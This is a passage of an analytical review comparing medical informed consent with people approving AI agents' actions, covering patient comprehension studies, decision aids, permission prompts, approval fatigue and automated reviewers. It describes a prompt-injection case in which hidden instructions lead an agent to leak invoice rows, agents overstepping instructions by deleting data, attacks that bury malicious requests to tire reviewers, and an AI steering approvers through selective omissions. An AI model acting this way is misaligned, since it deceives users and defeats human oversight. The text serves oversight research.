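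People do much better when they are well and can answer straight after reading. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026) gave 275 Romanian adults an online description of an imaginary procedure and eight multiple-choice questions, on which they averaged 6.81 correct answers. Most were young and university-educated, and none faced the procedure, so the result probably overstates how much real patients understand. Still, it suggests that some failures of understanding in hospitals come from illness, stress and forgetting, and that the information itself is often not too difficult.

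The pass mark can also change the result. *Assessment of the Factors Influencing the Patient's Comprehension of the Informed Consent* tested 201 American patients after a procedure to treat pain. The researchers counted a score of three to five as good understanding, and 29 per cent of the patients reached it. If the pass mark had been two, 57 per cent would have passed.

### Feeling informed without being informed

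Patients are not good at judging their own understanding. *How does feeling informed relate to being informed?* (2010) covered 2,575 Americans aged 40 or over who had made a decision about medication, cancer screening or surgery in the previous two years. More than a third gave themselves ten out of ten for how informed they felt. Overall, people who knew more were no more likely to give themselves a ten. There was some sign of a link for surgery, but it could have been due to chance. People who trusted their doctor were more likely to feel extremely well informed, for all three kinds of decision. Some people may have known more when they made the decision than when they were surveyed.

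The Argentine trial participants also overrated their knowledge of the trial. While 51.4 per cent rated it as high, only 14.3 per cent scored high when researchers tested them. The Romanian volunteers judged themselves somewhat more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35 between how well they thought they had understood and how well they did. A hospital that only asks patients whether they feel informed will learn little about how much they understand. In *Valid consent in the acute hospital setting*, 50 out of 52 patients were satisfied that they had made an informed decision, but nobody tested what they knew.

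O'Neill proposes that doctors start with a short explanation and let patients ask for more. This relies on patients noticing when they need more, but as Pietrzykowski and Smilowska point out, patients who do not realise that they have misunderstood something have no reason to ask about it. Someone approving an AI's plan could easily be in the same position, particularly if she already trusts the AI.

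### Two opposite lessons for AI

An optimist could argue that people might safely approve a superhuman AI's actions without understanding them very well, because millions of people have surgery safely without being able to pass a short test on it. This argument depends on patients' safety coming mainly from other things, such as the surgeon's skill, the research behind the treatment and colleagues who would object to a bad decision, and on something similar protecting people who use AI.

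The patients with broken hips fit the first assumption quite well, because better understanding would have changed few of their decisions. Most could not say what operation they had had, but 96 per cent said they would still have it if they knew all the risks.

Patients considering a stent may not be able to rely on doctors to rule out an unnecessary one. Among the cardiologists who saw no benefit from a stent in two of the hypothetical cases, 43 per cent said they would go ahead anyway. Foley, Rajkumar and colleagues (2024) write in *Why Does a Cardiologist Believe in a Therapy?* that cardiologists routinely use many treatments that lack support from placebo-controlled trials. Rahilly-Tierney and Nash (2008) surveyed doctors at an American medical centre for *Decision-making in percutaneous coronary intervention*. Only about a third replied, but 89 per cent of the non-cardiologists who did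 said that the specialist doing the procedure usually decided alone whether to use a stent. Where that is true, the patient's refusal may be the last check on an unnecessary stent, and a patient who thinks the stent will prevent a heart attack is unlikely to refuse.

The optimist also assumes that safety is the only purpose of consent. A patient who wrongly expects chemotherapy to cure her may get excellent care and still spend her last months in a way she would not have chosen had she understood this. Her authority over her own body is still a reason to respect her decision, but a programmer who approves an AI's changes to her employer's website has no such authority over the website.

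The Leipzig survey did not record whether the patients who failed the test came to more harm, so it cannot show that patients' safety depends mainly on their own understanding. This limits a pessimistic argument that the same studies could be used to make, that consent already fails with human doctors and so has no chance with a superhuman AI. The argument assumes that safety does depend mainly on patients' understanding, and that understanding gets worse as the capability gap grows.

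The evidence for the second assumption is also weak, because many of the facts that patients got wrong were simple. Patients need no medical training to understand "this treatment will not cure you". In the main analysis by Weeks and colleagues, education made no significant difference to whether patients knew this, although better-educated patients were less likely to think a cure "very likely". Hope, fear, age and trust in a cheerful doctor may explain many of these mistakes better than the difference in expertise. A healthy approver with no personal stake in the answer could avoid some of them.

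Consent can also give some protection to people who understand very little. Mary Schloendorff did not need to know anything about tumours to refuse an operation. Similarly, someone who wanted only a cheesecake can stop an AI that is about to buy a plane ticket, even if she knows nothing else about its plan. But she has to recognise what kind of action it is, and a superhuman AI might propose something that she could not recognise as harmful even in outline.

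In all the studies of patients, somebody knew the right answers, so the studies cannot show what would happen if no human did. Trials had already established what stents do, which is how Rothberg and colleagues could tell that 88 per cent of patients were wrong about them. If only the AI could forecast the effects of its proposal, researchers could still test whether an approver remembered what the AI had told her, but they would have no independent way to check whether it was true.

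## Whether decision aids and better explanations can close the gap

When researchers already know what a treatment does, as they did with stents, someone can explain it to patients in a form they can use. Decision aids are leaflets, videos or programs that set out a patient's options and help her weigh them. If they can make up for a patient's ignorance of medicine, something similar might help people who approve AI actions.

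### How a decision aid works

Decision aids are part of shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together. The doctor contributes medical knowledge and the patient says what matters to her. *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, from Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, describes the aids as supplementing the conversation between doctor and patient rather than replacing it.

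A decision aid for Nadine Montgomery would have first set out the choice between a vaginal birth and a planned caesarean, then given the benefits and harms of each. A 9 to 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck and a 0.2 per cent risk of nerve damage if they do are hard to combine in one's head. Natural frequencies, which are counts of people, make this easier. Of 10,000 diabetic women who give birth vaginally, 900 to 1,000 will have a baby whose shoulders get stuck. About two of those babies will have nerve damage in the arm, and fewer than one will go without oxygen for long enough to die or develop cerebral palsy. The aid would have shown matching counts for caesareans alongside these, and where the evidence was limited.

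The last part is an exercise in weighing values. According to *Physicians' intentions and use of three patient decision aids*, an aid can describe the options in enough detail for patients to imagine living with the physical, emotional and social effects, then guide them to consider which matter most. Two women given the same numbers might disagree about whether avoiding any chance of an emergency in the delivery room is worth a slower recovery from surgery.

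*The Meaning of Screening*, which concerns prenatal tests, notes that decision aids are particularly useful where no option is medically "correct". Many approvals of AI actions do have a correct option. A programmer whose agent is about to wipe a customer database needs to know that this is going to happen, and doesn't need help working out how she feels about it.

### What the trials of decision aids found

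*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) pooled 209 trials with 107,698 participants, covering 71 decisions. Compared with usual care, aids raised patients' knowledge by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Patients who used one were almost twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, and less likely to leave the decision to the doctor. They regretted their decisions about as much as other patients did. Using an aid during the consultation made it a minute and a half longer.

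The most important result is that patients who used an aid were 75 per cent more likely to make a choice that was both informed and in line with what they said mattered to them. Stacey and colleagues have only moderate confidence in that figure, because just 21 of the trials measured this outcome. In some trials, patients receiving "usual care" got no information at all, so part of the benefit may come from giving patients any information.

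A patient considering a stent needs to know what it will do for her, and she can learn this from a decision aid. She doesn't need to know how to thread the stent into an artery. Twelve points on a quiz leave the capability gap between her and the surgeon as wide as before, but less of that gap matters to her decision.

### Asking patients to explain it back

Many patients have no real choice between treatments and only need to understand an operation that a doctor has recommended. Glaser, Nouri and colleagues (2020), in *Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent*, reviewed 52 studies of 60 ways to help them. Written material improved understanding in 6 of 14 cases, audiovisual material such as videos and models in 15 of 27, and interactive programs in 11 of 13. In three methods, a clinician talked to the patient, checked what she had understood and then explained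 again, and all three improved understanding. Two of these used teach-back, in which patients tell the doctor the key points in their own words.

These are counts of successes, some of which may have been small. None of the 52 studies had a low risk of bias, and three is not many. But the pattern is plausible, given how badly the Leipzig anaesthetists judged their patients' understanding. A doctor who hears a patient describe the wrong operation knows at once that the explanation failed, but can't learn this by handing over a leaflet. None of the four written interventions that replaced the usual consent process improved understanding.

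Before a serious action, an AI agent could use teach-back by asking the approver what she expects to happen. The AI proposed on Arbital, which compares its users' expectations with its own forecast, could then correct her. But if the forecast were wrong, she would learn to repeat the AI's mistake.

Teach-back and similar discussions also lengthen the consultation, which hospitals often try to shorten. The three in the review added 2.3, 2.6 and 21 minutes. Leicht, Schuetze and colleagues (2026), in *Video‐Assisted Versus Conventional Surgical Informed Consent in Visceral Surgery*, studied 153 patients at a German hospital who were about to have a gallbladder or part of the bowel removed. Some watched a video before talking to the doctor, which cut the median conversation from 8.1 minutes to 1.5 for gallbladder operations and from 11.9 to 3.3 for bowel operations.

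Patients in both groups rated their own understanding of the operation highly, mostly with the top mark on a four-point scale, but people are poor judges of how much they have understood. The hospital also alternated between the two methods from one period to the next instead of assigning patients at random. The trial is good evidence that videos save doctors' time, but it does not show whether the patients who watched them knew as much as the others.

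### The same words from a doctor and from an AI

Allen and colleagues proposed that a language model could explain an operation at any hour and answer every question. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025) tested how the public would view this. Its 376 British participants all read the same conversation about removing a gallbladder, generated with GPT-4. Some believed that the patient had talked to the surgeon, some to a junior doctor, and some to an AI app called Consent-GPT. The patient could ask the app questions for two weeks, but could question the surgeon or junior doctor for only ten minutes on the morning of surgery.

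Most participants accepted the consent as valid whether the surgeon (97.6 per cent), the junior doctor (96.2 per cent) or the app (87.6 per cent) had obtained it. Satisfaction differed much more. Only 59.5 per cent would have been satisfied with the app, compared with 96.8 per cent for the surgeon, even though the app gave the patient far more time to deliberate.

Participants cared more about whether a complication had been disclosed than about whether the surgeon or the app had talked to the patient. They rated, from 0 to 100, how justified the patient would be in suing over the complication. With the surgeon, the median rating was 10 if the complication had been mentioned beforehand and 75 if it had not. With the app, the ratings were 20 and 81.

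The experiment measured how valid the consent seemed and did not test whether an app leaves patients better informed. Marking down identical words because a machine produced them might be sensible, even if it looks like prejudice. O'Neill advises looking for evidence that a speaker is competent and honest, and a patient who cannot check an explanation has to judge it partly by its source. These participants rated doctors 8.36 out of 10 for trustworthy medical information and specialised medical AI 4.12.

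### Showing an approver what an action would complete

A person approving an AI agent's action may need to know about something that happened several steps earlier. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A supplier's note contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor and the file name looks ordinary, so she can't tell from the request that sending the file would break her instruction.

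*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of presenting such requests. The first and simplest was a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the command. The third also included the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, called a ledger, contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. In the invoice case, the ledger showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer still had to judge whether the user had allowed that.

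Eighty volunteers, twenty for each display, made twelve decisions apiece. Half of the 960 requests were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% |
| Exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% |
| Ledger with the same facts | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% |

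Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the first display to the last, but most of that drop came from giving reviewers the facts at all. The ledger and the log held the same information, so the fair test of the ledger is to compare it with the log. Reviewers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between tasks and reviewers, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the ledger may have been no better than the log.

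Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests in a test where half the requests were unsafe. People who see a dangerous request once a month could easily do worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display, so the ledger gave no advantage where people would seem to need it most.

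A separate test, without human reviewers, suggests that some of these decisions should not reach a person. The software that would supply the ledger's facts can also block actions. When one agent was exposed to hostile text meant to mislead it, it carried out a forbidden action in 52 of 120 runs with blocking off and in 6 with blocking on.

The software relied heavily on the particular user's instruction about what was forbidden. It caught 69 of 80 violations spread over several steps, but when the researchers removed its access to that instruction, it caught only 30 and its false alarms tripled. What a warning should include depends on who is deciding, as with material risks in *Montgomery*.

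### Explanations, critics and debates

People can be given an explanation of how an AI reached its answer, in addition to the ledger of what an action would do. Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues (2024) use informed consent as a model for such explanations in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*. Doctors do not tell patients everything, and Menon and colleagues think AI developers could likewise offer several short explanations for different users instead of one complete account. They also warn that if a rule requires explanations, companies may do the bare minimum to comply, as hospitals can with consent forms.

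An explanation can sometimes expose an error to a person who doesn't know the right answer. For example, one image program told wolves from huskies by looking at the background. Someone who learns this knows not to rely on the program, even if she can't tell the animals apart herself. This works less well for a superhuman AI, because a reason that looks absurd to an official might be a discovery. Explanations of this kind are also only approximate for complex models. Doctors have a milder version of the problem, since they make some decisions by intuition and work out the justification afterwards.

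People might also use a second AI to criticize the first one's proposal, or have two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which researchers call debate. They hope the critic will find one doubtful step that the judge can check without checking the rest. That hope is reasonable in mathematics. A critic who denied that the Jacobian determinant was −2 everywhere would have to name a term that failed to cancel, and anyone could recalculate it. In a debate about the pension system, the two AIs might narrow their disagreement to how employers would respond over thirty years. That would be some progress, but the official still could not settle the question, and she might side with whichever AI argued better.

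Helping people find errors can also backfire. Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and others in which a new display helped people find mistakes in agents' records faster but also made them confident when they were wrong. Other research they cite found that explanations can lead people to rely on AI too much, unless the explanation makes the answer easier to check. An AI company that wants to know whether its explanations protect anyone should include some wrong answers and count how many of them people catch. Hossain and colleagues did not do this with their ledger, whose statements were all correct, though they call it a necessary next study.

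### Who writes the aid, and from what

Someone other than the cardiologist who hopes to insert the stent usually writes the decision aid, and can take its figures from published trials. Even at the German hospital, where doctors chose which video segments each patient saw, an outside company had made the segments. The ledger has a similar safeguard, because its facts come from a recorder that the agent cannot alter and never from the agent's own description of what it did.

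A superhuman AI that proposed wiping out a species of mosquito might be the only party able to write the decision aid for its own proposal. It could then steer the official without saying anything false. It might leave bed nets off the list of options, or ask her how she weighs children's lives against an insect and never mention the villagers' fish. The values exercise seems like the part of a decision aid that would carry over most easily, but it is also easy to use for steering, because whoever chooses the questions decides which consequences she thinks about.

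A more independent author could correct those omissions but would still have no outcome data. A decision aid's figure of two babies in 10,000 suffering nerve damage is based on births that doctors have observed. If an AI estimated a 2 in 10,000 chance that losing the mosquito will cause a famine, it would have no earlier releases of this kind to base the estimate on. The number would only reflect the AI's confidence, and printing it in the same format as the birth figure would make it look much better supported than it is.

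Decision aids are more promising for routine work, because agents repeat similar tasks so often that a company could count how many of its last 10,000 database changes had lost data, and how many it had managed to reverse. Few surgeons could offer a patient such a large record of their own results. A permission prompt that included those counts, kept by someone other than the agent, would show the programmer the risks that Anthropic's example prompt leaves out.

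### Whether an AI admits that it does not know

Decision aids also report scientific uncertainty, and an aid for a novel action would have to report a great deal of it. That requires an AI that admits ignorance instead of guessing. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests for this. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A model loses marks for a wrong answer but not for declining to answer.

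Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and reports the share on which the model gave a wrong answer. This guessing rate was lowest for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent and Command A+ at 14 per cent.

The guessing rate matters to an approver because nothing marks the wrong answers she sees. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a guessing rate of 50 per cent. It answers 20 of the other 40 wrongly and declines the rest, so a quarter of the 80 answers she sees are wrong. If the rate were 4 per cent, she would see about 62 answers, and only one or two would be wrong.

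An approver can't assume that the most knowledgeable adviser will also be the most candid about what it doesn't know. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model that Artificial Analysis lists, answered 68 per cent of the questions correctly but was not among the three models that guessed least.

Even a very low rate is limited evidence about a model's forecasts because, like any track record, it covers only questions whose answers people can check. A model might be careful about facts it hasn't learned and still be overconfident about the future.

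Admitting uncertainty can also prevent useful work. The software that Hossain and colleagues built returns "unknown" when its records are incomplete, so that missing evidence does not pass for safety. When they hid part of the record and blocked every action marked "unknown", the agent finished only 76.7 per cent of its legitimate tasks. A company frustrated by this might prefer an AI that always had an answer. But an official who reads that nobody knows what the release would do to the fish can ask for a smaller trial first, which she would have had no reason to do if the AI had filled the gap with a confident number.

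## Whether consent can cover thousands of fast decisions

A decision aid only helps someone who has time to use it. A patient may have weeks to think about one operation, while an AI agent can ask a programmer for approval dozens of times in an afternoon. Doctors and nurses also do far more to a patient than they could discuss with her, so medicine has several ways of getting permission for many actions at once.

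### How medicine avoids asking about everything

The GMC lets doctors rely on implied consent for some quick, barely invasive procedures, particularly examinations, because someone who comes to see a doctor presumably wants a diagnosis. The doctor must still explain the procedure beforehand, make clear that the patient can refuse, and stop immediately if the patient does. Medical Protection, which represents doctors in legal disputes, adds that a patient who holds out an arm for a blood sample still needs to understand the procedure.

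Many hospitals also ask patients to sign a general consent on admission, which covers routine care such as simple tests. Some intensive care units use a broader version because their patients need many procedures and relatives can be hard to reach. *Impact of a Clinical Decision Support Alert on Informed Consent Documentation* mentions an adult unit that carried out almost half of its procedures without documented consent until it introduced one "universal" consent for a list of them. Bundled consents improve record-keeping, and families and nurses are more satisfied with the care. Neither result shows that the families understood the procedures, and someone who signs for a dozen at once may well understand each one less.

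A patient who agrees to a laminectomy permits many cuts, clamps and stitches that nobody lists for her. The omission rarely matters in practice, because the steps all serve the operation she agreed to, and the surgeon has already told her about their serious risks. O'Neill might still object that she cannot have consented to steps she has never heard of.

Hospitals use standing orders to let nurses start common tests, such as a throat swab or a heart tracing, before a doctor has ordered them for that patient. According to the American Medical Association's *Are standing orders for routine care prohibited?* (2026), the hospital's medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders must approve each order and review it regularly. The order must state clearly when it applies, and a doctor or other responsible practitioner must promptly sign off on each use. The US Medicare agency, quoted by the law firm Horty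 Springer (2019), also forbids hospitals from using standing orders to push staff into clinical decisions they are not qualified to make. A standing order is the hospital's permission to the nurse, and the patient can still refuse the test, so it resembles a company's rules about what an AI agent may do more than a patient's consent.

Emergency medical technicians (EMTs), who treat people in ambulances, work under the most detailed rules of this kind. An EMT acts on behalf of a supervising physician and may perform only the interventions on a fixed list. In Alameda County, California, a 186-page manual sets out when to use each one and when not to. For example, an EMT should start CPR on someone who is unresponsive, isn't breathing and has no pulse, unless a relative produces a valid do-not-resuscitate order. If the manual does not cover a situation, the EMT calls a physician for instructions.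 If nobody answers, she does only what she is allowed to do without a physician's instructions. Afterwards she writes a report, which her supervisors can use to check her work and improve the manual.

People tolerate such broad permissions because the acts are familiar, the risks are low and everyone knows the custom. A patient who holds out her arm for a blood test has probably had one before, expects a bruise at worst, and knows roughly what the hospital will do with the sample. Holding out her arm would not justify a nurse taking a litre of blood or a laboratory selling her DNA sequence.

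An agent's action can look familiar when it isn't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but whoever approves it permits whatever code the script contains. People also have little settled custom about what a request to an agent includes. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program). The agent tries to delete the versions on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on her own computer.

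### What people do with permission prompts

If broad permission is risky, an agent could instead ask about every action. The most detailed evidence on how well this works comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That alone does not show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so they are willing to refuse when they have something they can judge.

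Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether people notice danger. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which part of their behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) blocked it. Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent). It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped 6 that it would have allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110.

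The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. However, each tester faced only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who had long sessions may have been less careful from the start.

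Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they might reasonably have assumed that nothing they approved could do real damage. A programmer who could lose a real customer database would probably block more than 13.6 per cent, although nobody knows how much more.

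Anthropic examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

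The automated check also makes mistakes that a careful person would not. In its earlier article, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. The company concluded that it was a big improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually read each one.

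Many people have stopped reading permission prompts. By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a paper from outside Anthropic, found a similar pattern in 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt had not shown what the command would do to the files. Some reports involved both.

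### How approving can wear down the approver

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Attention fades within a session, and they also worry that over months, people who leave a task to an agent get less practice at it and so become worse at judging whether the agent has done it well. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories and other automated systems in 1983. The machine takes over the routine work that kept the operator's skills sharp, but the operator still has to step in when something rare and difficult happens.

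Losing the ability to judge risks matters more for a programmer than for a patient. A patient doesn't need surgical skills, because her surgeon has a duty to explain the risks. A programmer looking at a permission prompt has to work out most of the risks herself. If she gradually loses that ability, she will be in the patient's position without a surgeon obliged to explain the risks.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could make itself worse. Companies can train an agent using people's approvals as evidence that it has done well. Tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so this training could produce more such summaries, and users would then check even less. This is a hypothesis, and much of the evidence for declining skills comes from people using AI for other things, such as writing essays.

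One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Some of the data in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) supports this. New users let Claude Code work without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. In terms of informed consent, they stopped giving permission in advance and relied on their freedom to withdraw. That is sensible if they notice a mistake in time and can undo it.

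Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies, several of them from other jobs that require sustained attention. A company could plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and give anyone who misses one a break or a different task. An agent could finish a whole unit of work and present the changes together, so that the reviewer sees how they fit. Reviewers should not benefit from saying yes. A hospital or a bank could organise all this, but a programmer working alone would find most of it difficult.

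Asking less often might help too. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first C requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. After n requests, where n is more than C, the chance that she catches a dangerous action is

1 − 0.02 × (n − C), or 0.2 if that is higher.

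A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would therefore catch 60 per cent of dangerous actions by her forty-fifth request. Turan applied the model to 125 actions that an AI had scored for risk. When the system asked this reviewer about all of them, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. That share fell to 42 per cent when the system asked about only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions, even though it let some dangerous actions pass without asking.

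No people took part, and the result follows largely from the fatigue that Turan built into the model. Still, the result shows why asking people to approve more actions is not always safer. An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by burying one malicious request among dozens of harmless ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers out.

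### Four working years to approve an 88-hour run

Even a reviewer who never tired would not have time to check thousands of fast decisions. In September 2026, an AI system built by OpenAI solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, by proving that the equations can produce infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the proof came from a group of about 10,000 agents working at once, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

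Suppose that all 10,000 worked the whole time, and that each took one action an hour that was important enough to need approval. Suppose also that each approval took 33 seconds, roughly the median time with the ledger that Hossain and colleagues tested. Then:

- 10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 actions
- 880,000 actions × 33 seconds = about 8,100 hours

That is about four years of full-time work for one person. To keep up with the agents, OpenAI would have needed about 92 reviewers working at all times, or about 280 people working eight-hour shifts. Each would have seen about 870 requests per shift. In Anthropic's test, people were missing about 95 per cent of dangerous commands after 50.

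One action an hour is only an assumption. The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, and a person spending 33 seconds on each would have needed about twelve working years to read them all.

Finding 280 people who could follow research-level mathematics and stay alert through hundreds of requests a day would have been a bigger obstacle for the company than paying them. At $100 an hour, 8,100 hours of review would have cost about $810,000. The computing cost several million dollars, according to Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

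In this case nobody needed to approve the steps. The agents worked isolated from the outside world, with a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI monitored them. They produced a proof, and another AI model then spent 17 hours turning it into a form that a computer could check. It did not matter how many bad ideas the agents had tried on the way. But if 10,000 agents were running a bank's accounts, their mistakes would affect customers as they happened, and no final check could make up for that.

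### Approving the plan

Plan approval looks like the closest match to consent to surgery, because the approver makes one decision in advance about a plan she can discuss and change. The 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that people take the decision seriously. But users may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so the rate does not show that they would notice a dangerous plan.

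A plan is also only a description of what the agent will do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its later actions. A surgeon who departs from the usual method may have to justify this to other surgeons, but an agent can carry out a plan in a very unusual way that no one expected.

Some work cannot start with a useful plan. OpenAI's researchers encouraged different groups of agents to try different approaches, then passed the most promising ideas between groups. A plan broad enough to cover all of this would have been little more than "try to solve the problem", so anyone approving it would have agreed to the goal but to almost nothing about how the agents would reach it.

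### Writing the rules in advance

Another remedy, based on general consent, is to have users decide beforehand what kinds of action an agent may take. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

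One group approved or refused every action the assistant proposed. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and asked people about the rest. The third group first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unwanted actions, about 40 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for those who decided every case and 54 per cent for those with the AI model. The difference between 40 and 60 per cent is statistically reliable, but the difference between 40 and 54 per cent may be due to chance.

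Of the 140 rules people wrote, 114 were "ask", so most decisions still came back to the user. Users who had written rules then said yes two times out of three, whereas people who decided every case approved the same kind of action only 40 per cent of the time. Users in the rule-writing group had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead there. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger, although Yan did not test this. Some of the difference could also come from recruitment, because Yan stopped assigning people at random near the end and put all the late arrivals in the group that wrote rules.

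Fewer prompts did not make people more careful here. People with the AI model saw 10 prompts instead of 18 and still blocked slightly fewer unwanted actions. This does not refute Turan, because 18 prompts in a session are probably too few to cause much fatigue.

Yan's volunteers had a few minutes to write rules for situations they had not yet faced. An EMT's manual comes from a medical bureaucracy that can revise it as evidence accumulates. The medical comparison therefore supports having a company's experts write, test and revise rules for everyone much more strongly than it supports asking each user to write her own.

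### Asking only about unusual or irreversible actions

An EMT calls a physician when something falls outside the manual, and an agent could similarly ask for approval only when its work departs from the plan or the rules. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reviewed existing agents and found that most instead worked from start to finish and left users to inspect the result.

Auto mode already does something like what the EMT does. The reviewing model has more than twenty default rules about what to block. When it blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

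It is hard to recognise when an action departs from what the user agreed to. In most of the cases that auto mode missed, the reviewing model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed changes to a program, has not agreed to let it overwrite the program's shared history. O'Neill found the same problem at Alder Hey. Anthropic has tried to correct the reviewing model's error by rewording its instructions, but has not found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

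Calling for help also works well for an EMT because the physician on the phone knows more medicine than the EMT does. A superhuman AI would be asking someone who knows less than it does. The human approver could still tell the AI what she wants, which may be all it needs to know. But if the AI asks because it has met a medical or economic situation that nobody has seen before, she is less able to judge that situation than the AI is.

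A simpler test is whether an action can be undone. People could let agents take reversible actions without approval and review only the rest. Anthropic found that only 0.8 per cent of almost a million actions by agents built on its models appeared irreversible, such as emails sent to customers. If the same share applied to the hypothetical 880,000 approvals, about 7,000 would remain. One person could review those in 65 hours, less time than the agents took.

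That is a huge saving, which makes this the most promising remedy. However, an AI model made the classification, and nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, where people routinely keep old versions of their work. Actions in hospitals or financial markets may be much harder to undo. Even a reversible mistake can do lasting harm if nobody notices it for a month. Anthropic also looked at each action separately, so it could not tell what their combined effect was.

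### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

In the case of the supplier's invoices, the agent could read the confidential rows, write a file and email the auditor. Only the combination of these actions broke the user's instruction to send totals.

Rules about single actions cannot catch this. The software that Hossain and colleagues built catches many such cases by keeping track of where each file came from. If an agent makes a new file z from files z₁ to zₖ, then z inherits the recorded origins of all of them:

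L(z) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Here L(z) lists everything that z may contain material from. The file for the auditor therefore stays linked to the confidential rows, even if the agent renames it or copies it many times.

With this memory, the software caught 69 of the 80 violations spread over several steps. It caught 48 without the links between files, and only 16 without any running record of what had already happened. An approver who sees one prompt at a time is in much the same position as the software without that record, unless she remembers the earlier steps herself.

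Medicine has a similar problem. A patient can consent on different days to two drugs that are safe alone but dangerous together. Consenting to each drug doesn't protect her from the combination, so she depends on a pharmacist or doctor who can see the full list of her drugs and knows which ones interact.

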